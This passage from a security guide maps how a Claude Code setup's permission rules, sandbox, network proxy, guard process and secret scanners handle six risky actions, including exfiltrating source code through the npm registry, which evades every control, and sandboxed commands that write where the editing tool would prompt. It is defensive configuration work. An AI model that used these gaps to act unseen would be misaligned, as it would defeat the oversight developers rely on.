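Suppose the developer has set up the controls from the earlier sections on a Linux laptop:

- Claude Code runs in Manual mode with the earlier permission rules. They allow edits in `src/cart`, deny reads of `.env`, deny pushes and require approval for commits.
- The sandbox has the stricter file settings, and its commands run without a prompt.
- The network proxy allows only `registry.npmjs.org` and doesn't decrypt traffic. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes it refuse other hosts without asking.
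- A guard process under its own account logs file changes in the project but doesn't block them.
- A pre-commit hook scans for secrets. The code host scans pushes, and it requires a path check and a colleague's review before a merge.

The `.env` file is unreadable to the agent's tools, but the developer has pasted the payment key into the conversation while explaining an error. The controls would then handle six possible actions as follows:

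| Action | What stops it | What records it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `src/cart/total.js` with its editing tool | nothing, since the edit is allowed | the guard process and the Git diff | the path check can't tell whether the new total is right |
| A shell command rewrites `src/checkout/page.js` | the path check, before the merge | the guard process and the Git diff | the permission rules and the sandbox |
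| A test script opens `.env` | the sandbox | the command's output, if the script prints the error | the permission rules and the guard process |
| A package uploads the shop's source code to an unknown server | the network proxy | the command's result, which names the host | the permission rules and the guard process |
| A package uploads the source code to the npm registry | nothing | nothing in this setup | every control |
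| The agent commits a file containing the payment key | the secret scanner, if it recognises the key | the guard process logs the new file | the sandbox and the permission rules, if the developer approves the commit |

The editing tool would bring up a prompt before changing the checkout page, but the sandboxed command can change it without one. The developer could add the checkout directory to `denyWrite`, which would stop the command and its child processes from writing there. This is sensible when the task clearly doesn't need the directory.

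The sandbox keeps the test script from opening `.env`, but the script could still read a copy of the key in an environment variable. Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove named variables before each sandboxed command runs. It can also inject secrets as Docker Sandboxes does, which requires the proxy to decrypt traffic. As with file paths, the setting protects only the credentials the developer has listed.

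Two of these results depend on the sandbox running. Without `failIfUnavailable`, a missing package could let both the read of `.env` and the upload to the unknown server succeed. Strict network refusal requires `strictAllowlist`, which Claude Code ignores in a repository's settings, so the developer must set it in their personal settings or the organisation must set it centrally. Without it, Manual mode would show a prompt and auto mode would leave the decision to a classifier, which can miss a harmful request.

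The upload to the npm registry is the largest gap, because the proxy checks only the hostname. If the package includes an attacker's login, it could publish the source code where anyone can read it. The download-only filter described earlier would block the upload. Cutting off network access before the tests run would also block it, unless the upload happened during installation.

The code host isn't among the allowed domains in this setup, so the developer pushes by hand after looking at the diff.

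The format of the payment key mostly determines whether the commit gets through. The approval prompt shows the `git commit` command but not necessarily the file's contents, so the developer could easily approve it. If the hook's scanner detects the key, Git cancels the commit. If it doesn't, the code host's scanner may miss the key for the same reason, and only a person reading the diff is likely to find it. To test this safely, the developer can try to commit an invented key of the same format in a scratch repository and check whether the hook blocks the commit.
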